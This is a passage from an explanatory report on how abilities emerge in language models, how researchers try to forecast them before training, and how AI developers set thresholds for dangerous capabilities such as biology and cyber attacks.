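1. A previous-token head, in an early layer, adds to each token's internal representation some information about the token before it. The representation of "Quill" now includes the fact that it followed "Marta".
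2. An induction head, in a later layer, looks for a token that followed an earlier "Marta". It finds "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

This works even if the name never appeared in the training data. It is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its prompt without changing its weights.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises a 2022 study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, in-context learning reduced the model's loss by less than 0.15 nats, and afterwards by about 0.4. A nat is the unit of loss when researchers use natural logarithms. A reduction of 0.4 nats means that the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability as it would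 have without in-context learning, compared with less than 1.2 times before the change. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models did not go through the change, which makes sense because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

The previous-token heads formed first. Alone, they do little to help a model continue a repeated pattern, so the score improved only when the induction heads could use them. In the grokking network, by contrast, the general method was already there but the memorised answers obscured it. Both networks made progress internally while their scores stayed flat. The evidence that this progress was gradual is stronger for modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues could measure it throughout training. For induction heads, the evidence is mainly the order in which the parts appeared.

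### Runs that differ only in their seed

The random seed determines a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training data. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing new random values for all of them. Yet studies of scale usually plot only one run at each model size.

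Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained up to 250 models at each size, identical except for the seed. On several tasks, the runs split into a group that learned the ability and a group that did not:

| Task | Models | Runs per setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 heads per layer | 200 | Successful runs first appeared at 3 layers or 2 heads, alongside many failures |
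| Count through 60 numbers after training on up to 30 | 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 heads per layer | 250 | No one-layer model succeeded; many larger sizes produced both successes and failures |
| Answer MMLU questions | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters | 80 | With 10% MMLU data, the smaller model's runs split; the larger model's all reached about 25% or more |
| Turn statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 | At 3 layers, runs clustered around 70%; at 6, most scored 100% and some 0% |

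On the addition task, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the sums right. No run succeeded below a minimum model size. Above it, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both grew gradually with size. But the most common result jumped from near zero to a high score at one particular size, well above the minimum. A researcher with one run per size would probably have seen that jump and concluded that smaller models could not learn the task. By choosing among the seeds, Zhao and colleagues could also produce a nearly straight line from the same experiment.

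All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split. The researchers rescored the addition runs by the loss on the worst token in each answer, a measure with no cutoff, and still found two groups. They also found two groups in the loss on MMLU, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group with p below 0.001.

The MMLU result is less impressive than it looks. Training many language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took already trained Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news and MMLU questions. The failing runs scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models did not give valid multiple-choice answers. So the successful and failing runs differed mostly in whether the model had learned the answer format. The appendix also lists 20 runs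 per setting for the larger model, not 80.

In the grammar task, larger models followed a rule more consistently, but it was not always the correct rule. To turn "The dog that can't swim will bark" into a question, a model has to move "will", the main verb's auxiliary. A model that simply moves the first auxiliary produces "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fit both rules. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and a few learned the wrong one, while three-layer models followed neither consistently.

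The counting task may explain some of the curves Wei described, in which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise. As the researchers widened the models, average accuracy fell and then rose because the share of runs that succeeded dipped. Accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout.

Zhao and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Du and colleagues, who found that models with equal pre-training loss performed equally well. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training loss formed one smooth cluster across seeds, but MMLU loss split into several clusters. Both findings could hold if seeds matter most near the point where an ability first becomes learnable. Du and colleagues' models covered a much wider range, so most were probably well above or below that point.

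### How a smooth average becomes a jump

A made-up example shows how much this matters when there is only one run per size. Suppose a run that learns an ability scores 90% and a run that doesn't scores 10%. Over five model sizes, the share of seeds that learn it rises from 20% to 80%. The last three columns show what three developers might see if each trained one model at each size:

| Model size | Share of seeds that learn | Average score | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
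| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 38% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 65% | 62% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises by 12 points from each size to the next, but no single run scores close to 50%. Developer A would place the jump at the fifth size and developer B at the second. Developer C would see the ability appear, disappear and return. In this example, a developer has about a 42% chance of seeing one clean jump and a 55% chance of seeing the score fall at least once. In the remaining 4% of cases, all five models score the same.

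Estimating the true average accurately takes many runs. With ten runs at the middle size, the estimate's standard error would be about 13 points, more than the difference between one size and the next. With 100 runs, it would be 4 points.

### Ten runs of Pythia

Zhao and colleagues showed that seeds matter, but they did not show what differs inside the models that succeed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for this difference in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run.

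The first task was to complete a string that had already appeared once in the prompt. The researchers counted the ability as present once the model's most likely next token was the correct one. Some of the smallest models never learned the task. All ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million, although ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Models of the same size learned the task at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

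In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the metric did not create the jump. Over the same interval, some attention heads changed from attending to all earlier tokens about equally to attending to only a few, which researchers call a sparse pattern. One head began attending to the previous token, and another to the token the model needed to copy, much as in an induction circuit.

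The researchers then used patching to test whether these patterns mattered. In the last checkpoint without the ability, they replaced the attention patterns of some heads with those of the same heads at the next checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. Patching 16 heads recovered most of the rise in probability. They had chosen the heads that each raised the probability most on the same example, so some improvement was inevitable, but it could have been smaller. Evidently, the older checkpoint could already do most of the remaining computation once its heads had the right attention patterns.

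Similar tests worked on three more tasks: repeating the end of a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

To find out why such patterns are hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained other small transformers on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one task, each output depended on whether three specific bits out of 16 contained an odd or even number of ones. A model that uses only two of those bits does no better than guessing, because the third can always reverse the answer. Training therefore gives it little reward for being partly right. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. Patterns that involved about half the bits, which have the most possible combinations, were the hardest to learn. With 32 bits, the models learned almost nothing beyond the simplest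 patterns in 10,000 steps.

On another artificial task, with a much longer input, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct pattern, learning began within about 100 steps, so the delay had come from finding which parts of the input to attend to.

In the Pythia results, the attention patterns and the ability appeared in the same interval, with no sign of the gradual internal build-up that Nanda and colleagues found. But most checkpoints were about 2 billion tokens (1,000 steps) apart. If Pythia's induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, only one checkpoint would fall inside that period. A gradual change could easily have happened unseen between two checkpoints.

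The ability also appeared at different times for different examples of the same task. In the 410-million-parameter models, the heads used for two examples of the copying task overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but many of them differed. A benchmark score averages over hundreds of items, so it can rise smoothly even if the model learns each item suddenly.

### Three views of emergence

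Some researchers see emergence as a phase transition, like water boiling. In a phase transition, an order parameter such as density changes sharply when a control parameter such as temperature passes a critical value. For a neural network, the control parameter might be model size or training time, and the order parameter some measure of ability. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. They report that several statistics of the words it produced changed together early in training, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence, because any model that learns to spell has to go from fragments to words at some point. The paper also cites a stronger case by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who modelled grokking as a sudden switch from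 a memorising solution to a general one when the general one becomes more stable.

Krakauer and colleagues doubt the comparison because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" combines huge numbers of parameters and pieces of text that depend on one another. They also say it is unclear whether language models have distinct phases at all. Perhaps the best answer to this second objection is Zhao and colleagues' two groups of runs, successful and failed, at the same size. These groups resemble water and steam, which can coexist at the boiling point.

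Krakauer and colleagues' stricter definition of emergence requires a compact internal description, in which a few new variables can explain what the system does without reference to each individual weight. A sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient. They point out that a computer program may work only once its last piece is in place, and nobody would call that emergence.

By this standard, the modular-addition network is a very good example. Ten internal directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, account for nearly all of about 1.4 million outputs, and they also work for pairs of numbers the network has never seen. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a change from rote memorisation to principled understanding. Results from other networks are less clear. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a model that learned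 only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to form an internal picture of the board. A later study concluded that this picture was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

A third view, which Krakauer and colleagues attribute to Lu and colleagues (2024), is that most reported emergent abilities come from two general improvements rather than from separate abilities. Lu and colleagues argue that larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt, and that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, makes them better at following requests. Both improvements are predictable, and together they raise scores on many tasks. The split on MMLU between models that had and had not learned the answer format fits this view well. Induction heads may be part of the mechanism, but they form early in training even in small models, so they cannot explain why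 three-digit addition appeared only in the largest versions of GPT-3.

Each explanation requires different evidence. To test Lu and colleagues' explanation, researchers can evaluate models before instruction tuning and with no examples in the prompt. If the larger model's advantage disappears, it came mainly from better use of the prompt; otherwise, something else improved. To test for a phase transition, they need to train models from many random seeds at closely spaced sizes and see whether the models split into two distinct groups at a definite size. To support a compact description, they have to find its variables inside the model, use them to predict the model's answers to unfamiliar inputs, and show that changing the variables changes the answers.

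One ability could pass all three tests. A new circuit for using examples might form abruptly, allow a compact description of what the model does, and improve dozens of benchmarks together. Researchers have not run any of these tests on most of the famous jumps in large models, so it is still unclear which view fits those jumps.

### From small models to large ones

The best evidence about mechanisms comes from networks far smaller than today's leading models, and from tasks such as adding two numbers or repeating a string. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. A model that plans an attack on a company network probably uses many circuits, and nobody can write down the correct attention pattern for that task in advance. This work also requires weights and checkpoints, which developers of the leading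 models rarely share with outsiders.

The effect of the seed is even harder to study at full size, because a developer is unlikely to pay for a second training run just to see how much the result varies. It can instead train several small models with different seeds, or repeat only the post-training of a large one. If the small models already fall into two groups on a task, that is a reason to expect the same at larger sizes. Repeating the post-training shows how much that stage adds to the variation. Neither method shows how much chance affected the result of the large pre-training run.

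Comparing models from different companies is a poor substitute for comparing training runs that differ only in their random seed, because the companies' models also differ in data and design. If two companies' models are about equally good in general but only one has a particular ability, the cause may be either something its developer did or the random seed.

A developer that finds an ability missing from one large model therefore knows very little about whether another run of the same size would produce it. By the rule used earlier for failed attempts, one failed run rules out, with 95% confidence, only the possibility that more than 95% of such runs would produce the ability. A developer that trains a new model at the same scale, even with the same recipe, needs to test again for the abilities the previous model lacked.

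## Forecasting a capability before it appears

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they spend months training it. If existing models already do a task better than chance and improve smoothly, developers can extrapolate from their scores to a much larger model. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results this way, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. If every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) calls forecasting in this second case "emergence prediction" and describes it as unsolved. To make such forecasts, researchers have looked for traces of ability that ordinary tests miss, or tried to make the ability appear early in a small model.

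### Counting very rare successes

A model that scores zero on a test can still have a small success rate. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures such rates with a method called PassUntil. The evaluator samples answers to an item, checking each one immediately, until r answers are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on an item after a very large number of attempts, such as 100,000.

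To turn these rates into a forecast, they assume that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power law in model size. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants fitted to small models. If this is right, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log N is a straight line. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and a model three times as large succeeds once in 1,000. The line then predicts success rates of 1.6%, 8% and 22% for the next three threefold increases in size. A 100-item test would probably show zero for the first two models, and the later rise would look like a jump.

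Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each series on a different mixture of text. They fitted the curve to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the largest model's performance. They tried fitting it to the average score and also to each item separately, because easy items approach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. For items that small models almost never passed, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

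| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% comes from the best of these eight forecasts. The other seven missed by between 1.7% and 21% of the actual value. Those are still good results for success rates below 6%, but the forecasts extended only to a model 1.6 times as large as the largest one used in the fit.

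The method did worse on eight tasks that require a model to follow unusual patterns in its prompt. On five, the success rate grew increasingly faster than the straight line predicted, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded even in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. Hu and colleagues show that having several steps in a task cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the usual curve, because the hardest step eventually limits progress. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for a task, and that a faster-improving circuit takes over as models grow. A curve based on this idea fitted the data better, but it had more constants to adjust, and they call their check of the explanation superficial.

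PassUntil does not suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the tiny success rates it measures. Estimates from one or two successes are also biased upwards. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and each test stops at the first success, after K attempts, the estimate 1/K averages nearly 7 in 1,000. If each test instead runs until r successes, with r at least 2, the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased. Cost is a bigger obstacle for dangerous abilities. A computer can check 100,000 short programs, but a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy cyber range typically cost $168, and 100,000 runs at that price would cost nearly $17 million.

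### Making the jump come earlier

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to improve at a higher pre-training loss than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt. The more training examples it gets, the weaker the model can be when it starts to improve. An evaluator can therefore find where improvement starts in small models, measure how that point moves as the number of training examples shrinks, and estimate where it would be with almost none.

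The calculation uses two formulas. The score stays flat until the loss L falls to a threshold E, then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C.

The researchers fit all the constants together, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting value of E is the forecast.

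They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They made the forecasts using checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked them against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. The four tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). All four forecasts met the researchers' criterion for success, falling within 0.1 nats of the true threshold.

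That criterion is fairly loose. In a later experiment with Meta's LLaMA 2, Snell and colleagues estimated that 0.15 nats separated a model with 70 billion parameters from one with 325 billion. An error of 0.1 nats could therefore correspond to a model two or three times too large or too small.

To see how early the method works, the researchers removed the most advanced checkpoints from the fit and repeated the forecast. They could forecast the threshold using models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model past it on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure comes from the earliest successful forecast, although one from slightly more advanced checkpoints narrowly failed. If the largest training runs keep growing at their average pace since GPT-3, a little over threefold a year, forecasts this early would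 give seven to fifteen months of warning.

In the LLaMA 2 experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this.

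The researchers do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability the model already has. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. For a dangerous task, an evaluator would need good demonstrations to train on, and the fine-tuned model might itself need protection.

### Placing many models on common axes

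Few organisations can train a series of models just to make a forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses models that others had already trained. It collects scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, before any instruction tuning.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each family, these combined scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same amount of computation.

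The last step is to fit a curve from the three axes to the task of interest:

score = h / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))).

Here S₁ to S₃ are a model's positions on the axes, h is the highest possible score, usually 1, and the remaining constants come from the fit. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they used even weaker models because too many of the 47 already scored near 100%.

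The forecasts matched the later scores much more closely than forecasts based on training computation did. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas remained accurate. In a separate test on two benchmarks for AI agents, the researchers forecast GPT-4's performance from weaker models, though they had only one or two models on each benchmark to check the forecasts against.

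This approach takes little computing power, and outsiders can use it. Ruan and colleagues got similar results for prompting methods with only 12 well-chosen models. However, their best forecasts of sudden gains used some models that already scored slightly above chance, so the method mostly predicts how fast an ability will grow once it has begun. Because the method relies on what models have in common, it would also underestimate an unusual strength, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning. The main results predate reasoning models, which may have changed how abilities correlate.

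### Following an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still follow someone else's solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a model an expert's solution one token at a time and records how well the model predicts each next token. This takes little compute because the model does not have to write anything.

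They use ten measures at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely. They then average each measure in eight ways, for example by giving extra weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was uncertain:

proxy = Σ(wₜ × mₜ) / Σwₜ,

where mₜ is the measure at token t and wₜ is its weight. This makes 80 proxy metrics. In their tests the "experts" were stronger AI models, and the researchers kept solutions with wrong answers.

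Researchers first ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, such as competition mathematics and graduate science. They learned the best combination of proxies from four benchmarks and used it to predict the rankings on the other two. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The best single proxy reached 0.54, so most of the improvement over web-text loss came from combining proxies. The 0.81 may be slightly too high, because 60% of the ranked models had also been used to set the combination, although on other benchmarks.

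They then forecast scores within one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to forecast accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with a proxy, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with computation. The results varied widely between tasks:

| Benchmark | Error with proxy | Error with loss | Error with computation |
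| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.1 points | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The proxy was best on five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe it as comparable on the other five, but this is hard to accept for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. All ten forecasts come from a single training run.

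For the hard reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the pre-training curves of the proxies, not the scores. An evaluator who sees a proxy rise while every score is still zero would know that something was improving, but would need results from more capable models to learn the proxy value at which successes begin. The method always gives the model correct steps up to that point, so it does not test whether the model can recover from its own mistakes, which Irregular found to be a common weakness in long cyber tasks. Patel and colleagues have not tested the method on agents.

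### Why many forecasts fail

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The team includes all three researchers who made the mirage argument.

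Researchers measured how closely each item's score tracked training computation at each step of the score's calculation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of items. The next step divides that probability by the total for all the options, which reduced the share of items with a correlation that strong to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

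Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the strongest wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that is not an option. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though the correct option has become twice as likely. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such shifts do not cancel out over many items, and that the Brier score does not solve the problem, because it also depends on the wrong options. They propose forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each item. This may be difficult, since that probability can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the correct option is the same.

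The problem extends beyond multiple-choice tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed data from two earlier projects and found that changing the training text, the text used to measure loss, or the task could change the scaling curve, so a good fit in one setting did not guarantee one in another. Even with the same text, more often than not there was no predictable curve. Some scores fell before they rose, some showed no trend, and others jumped.

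The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the success rate is 1% at one model size and 2% at twice that size. The curve that Hu and colleagues use predicts 13% after four more doublings, while an S-shaped curve like the one Ruan and colleagues use predicts 25%. Both curves fit the two known scores exactly, so we can't tell from those scores which is right.

Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and accept that better measurement may help. Berti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that forecast abilities from simpler, related tasks and found emergent ones harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. The review by Lourie, Hu and Cho is still a good reason to distrust a forecast that rests on a few successful examples. Snell and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues mostly tested tasks on which larger models were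 already known to improve, whereas an evaluator has to choose a task without knowing whether it will be predictable.

### A warning from inside the network

An evaluator can watch a single training run for an internal sign that an ability is about to form, instead of comparing models of different sizes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction needs a previous-token head, which forms first.

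Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language. The goal was to forecast when a model would become much better at predicting repeated text than new text, by at least 2 nats in two tests in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecasting alarm went off when the previous-token score of a head in the first layer reached 0.10.

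The alarms came in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Rank correlation alone would have made this rule look like a good forecast, even though it detected the change as it happened.

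Howe used the first 15 runs to set an interval 300 steps wide around each forecast. All 15 remaining runs fell inside their intervals. Without the alarm, an interval would have needed to be nearly six times as wide to cover all 30 runs.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs. The interval covered all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition, and nine of ten with a different language made in the same way. Again there were no false alarms.

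Howe next built a language to make the rule fail. In the earlier languages, previous-token heads were useful only for copying repeated text. In the new one, the next token also depended on the previous token, so training rewarded these heads even when there was nothing to copy. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction. These heads are only one of the parts induction needs, so their appearance did not show that the ability would follow.

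A stricter rule, which Howe had written down beforehand, also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour at the same test. It gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs in the new language or ten in the first language, and its median warning in the new language was 1,900 steps. With only twenty blocked runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The fixed gap of 975 steps was also fragile. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, the gap grew by a factor of 2.27. Across 80 runs, the event came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. A new interval, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step, covered all five runs of another blind test. This interval is much less precise, since an alarm at step 5,000 would give a range from step 5,550 to step 6,800.

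The paper is a preprint by one author, who ran the experiments on a single consumer graphics card and registered the predictions in his own public repository instead of with a third party. He studied very small models and only one ability, whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. In checkpoints from three families of public models, the previous-token head also forms before induction. However, these checkpoints can't show whether the rule predicts when an individual run acquires induction, because all the Pythia models Howe tested acquired it after about the same amount of text.

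### What a forecast has to show

Howe's tests are more useful as a standard for forecasts than as evidence about large models. A forecaster should define the event in advance, for example as "completes the whole cyber range in at least three of ten runs with 100 million tokens". Otherwise, they can choose whichever definition fits the results. They should also state how much warning the forecast gives and how uncertain it is. They should test the method on cases where the ability never arrives, then settle every detail before trying it on new cases.

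| Method | Event or score to forecast | Warning | Stated uncertainty | Cases without the ability | Test on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PassUntil | Success rate of a larger model | 1.6 times the size | None for the main forecasts | None | Forecast reportedly made before training |
| Fine-tuning | Loss at which scores start to rise | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | 90% interval | None | Held-out models that already existed |
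| Common axes | Scores of stronger models | Varies with the models | Average error on held-out models | None | 20 models released later |
| Proxy metrics | Accuracy later in training | About 18 times the computation | Average error over ten tasks | None | Held-out checkpoints that already existed |
| Internal precursor | Induction above a fixed level | 975 steps at first | Intervals with measured coverage | 33 blocked runs | Three blind tests |

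Only Howe measured false alarms, which matter because a method that always predicted an ability would soon appear would do well in a study where every ability did appear. Of the other tests, Ruan and colleagues' test on later models is the best, because they could not have adjusted their formulas to results that did not yet exist. The proxy metrics forecast furthest ahead, but they did so on benchmarks that require predicting how much a score will improve, not whether an ability will appear.

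People's forecasts should meet the same standard. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Because the prediction specified an event and a deadline, it was clearly wrong when two models later solved it. A record of many such predictions, each with a probability, would show how much to trust future ones.

### Forecasting a dangerous ability

Forecasting when a model could take over a company network, for example, would raise several problems that these studies avoid. Nobody knows which internal parts such an ability needs, so evaluators have no equivalent of the previous-token head to watch. Tests of the whole task are too expensive to repeat thousands of times, and evaluators may have few expert solutions to use for fine-tuning or proxy metrics.

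The developer usually has only one full-size training run, so it cannot calibrate an interval on 30 seeds. It also has no similar run in which the ability could not form, though Howe suggests making such runs by removing the training data that the ability needs. A developer could do this with small models if it knew which data to remove, but a rule that gives few false alarms on small models might still fail at full size. In Howe's separate experiments on grokking, the monitor that best avoided false alarms gave no useful warning once he changed the training method.

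Such changes are normal at AI companies. Most of these forecasts also concern models before post-training, so they would miss an ability that appeared after the developer rewarded a model for solving long tasks. Developers could instead run small post-training experiments and extrapolate from the results, but they would have to show that the new curves are reliable, as Lourie, Hu and Cho recommend for any new setting.

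Every forecasting method requires someone to name the ability first. A forecast limited to Anthropic's stated training goals would have left out the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluators can reduce the risk of missing an ability if, before training begins, they forecast performance in every domain in their test battery, including harmless ones. The harmless domains give them more forecasts to check, so they learn sooner how often their methods are wrong.

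## Setting the thresholds that flag a concern

A test score leads to action only if someone has decided which score is alarming. Developers who choose a threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just above them, because a release date and a lot of money may depend on it. Leading companies therefore publish frameworks that list their capability thresholds and what the company will do at each one.

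### From a feared harm to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts by defining a severe harm as one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks an area of ability only if there is a plausible route from AI to such a harm, tests can measure the ability, people could not have done the same thing with the tools of about 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair. Biology and chemistry, cyber security and AI self-improvement meet these conditions. Persuasion did not, so OpenAI dropped it in 2025.

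The next step is to name the ability that the harm requires. Terrorists who want to use a known pathogen mostly lack skill, so a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

Evaluators then choose tests as proxies for that ability, since they cannot ask novices to build a weapon. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information about five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and whether it can solve laboratory problems. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score that means the model may have reached the level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.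 The committee must judge all the evidence together and is not bound by the scores, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

The tests can measure skills that are only distantly related to the harm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three tests that OpenAI ran in November 2026. One asked the model to predict which hypotheses 21 unpublished biology experiments would support. Another graded the accuracy and novelty of its methods in computational biology, on the theory that scientific creativity could lead to unanticipated threats. In the third, the model worked on three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI calls all three exploratory, which is fair because a share of correct predictions based on 21 experiments has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, and a model could be inventive with algorithms but poor at laboratory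 work.

Fixing the score in advance gives little protection if the company can reword the level itself. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that can "significantly help" people who pose a threat. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report says that its models may give people who pose a threat significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording has an advantage, because evaluators can test whether a team with a model matches a team with an expert, while even a good search engine might "significantly help" someone. But Anthropic changed the wording when its models may already have met the old threshold, and setting thresholds in advance is supposed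 to prevent such changes.

### Rule-out tests and tests that show an ability

A rule-out test is much easier than the dangerous task it is meant to rule out. If a model can't write a correct protocol for a routine experiment, it is very unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, since many harmless models would also pass. To show that a model has a dangerous ability, evaluators need a test close to the real task, such as having the model take over a defended network.

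Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the feared ability. With made-up pass rates, Bayes' rule gives their new estimate after each result:

| Test | Passes if it has the ability | Passes if it lacks the ability | Estimate after a fail | Estimate after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-out test | 98% | 30% | 0.7% | 45% |
| Rule-out test, very uneven model | 80% | 30% | 7% | 40% |
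| Rule-out test, saturated | 98% | 95% | 9% | 21% |
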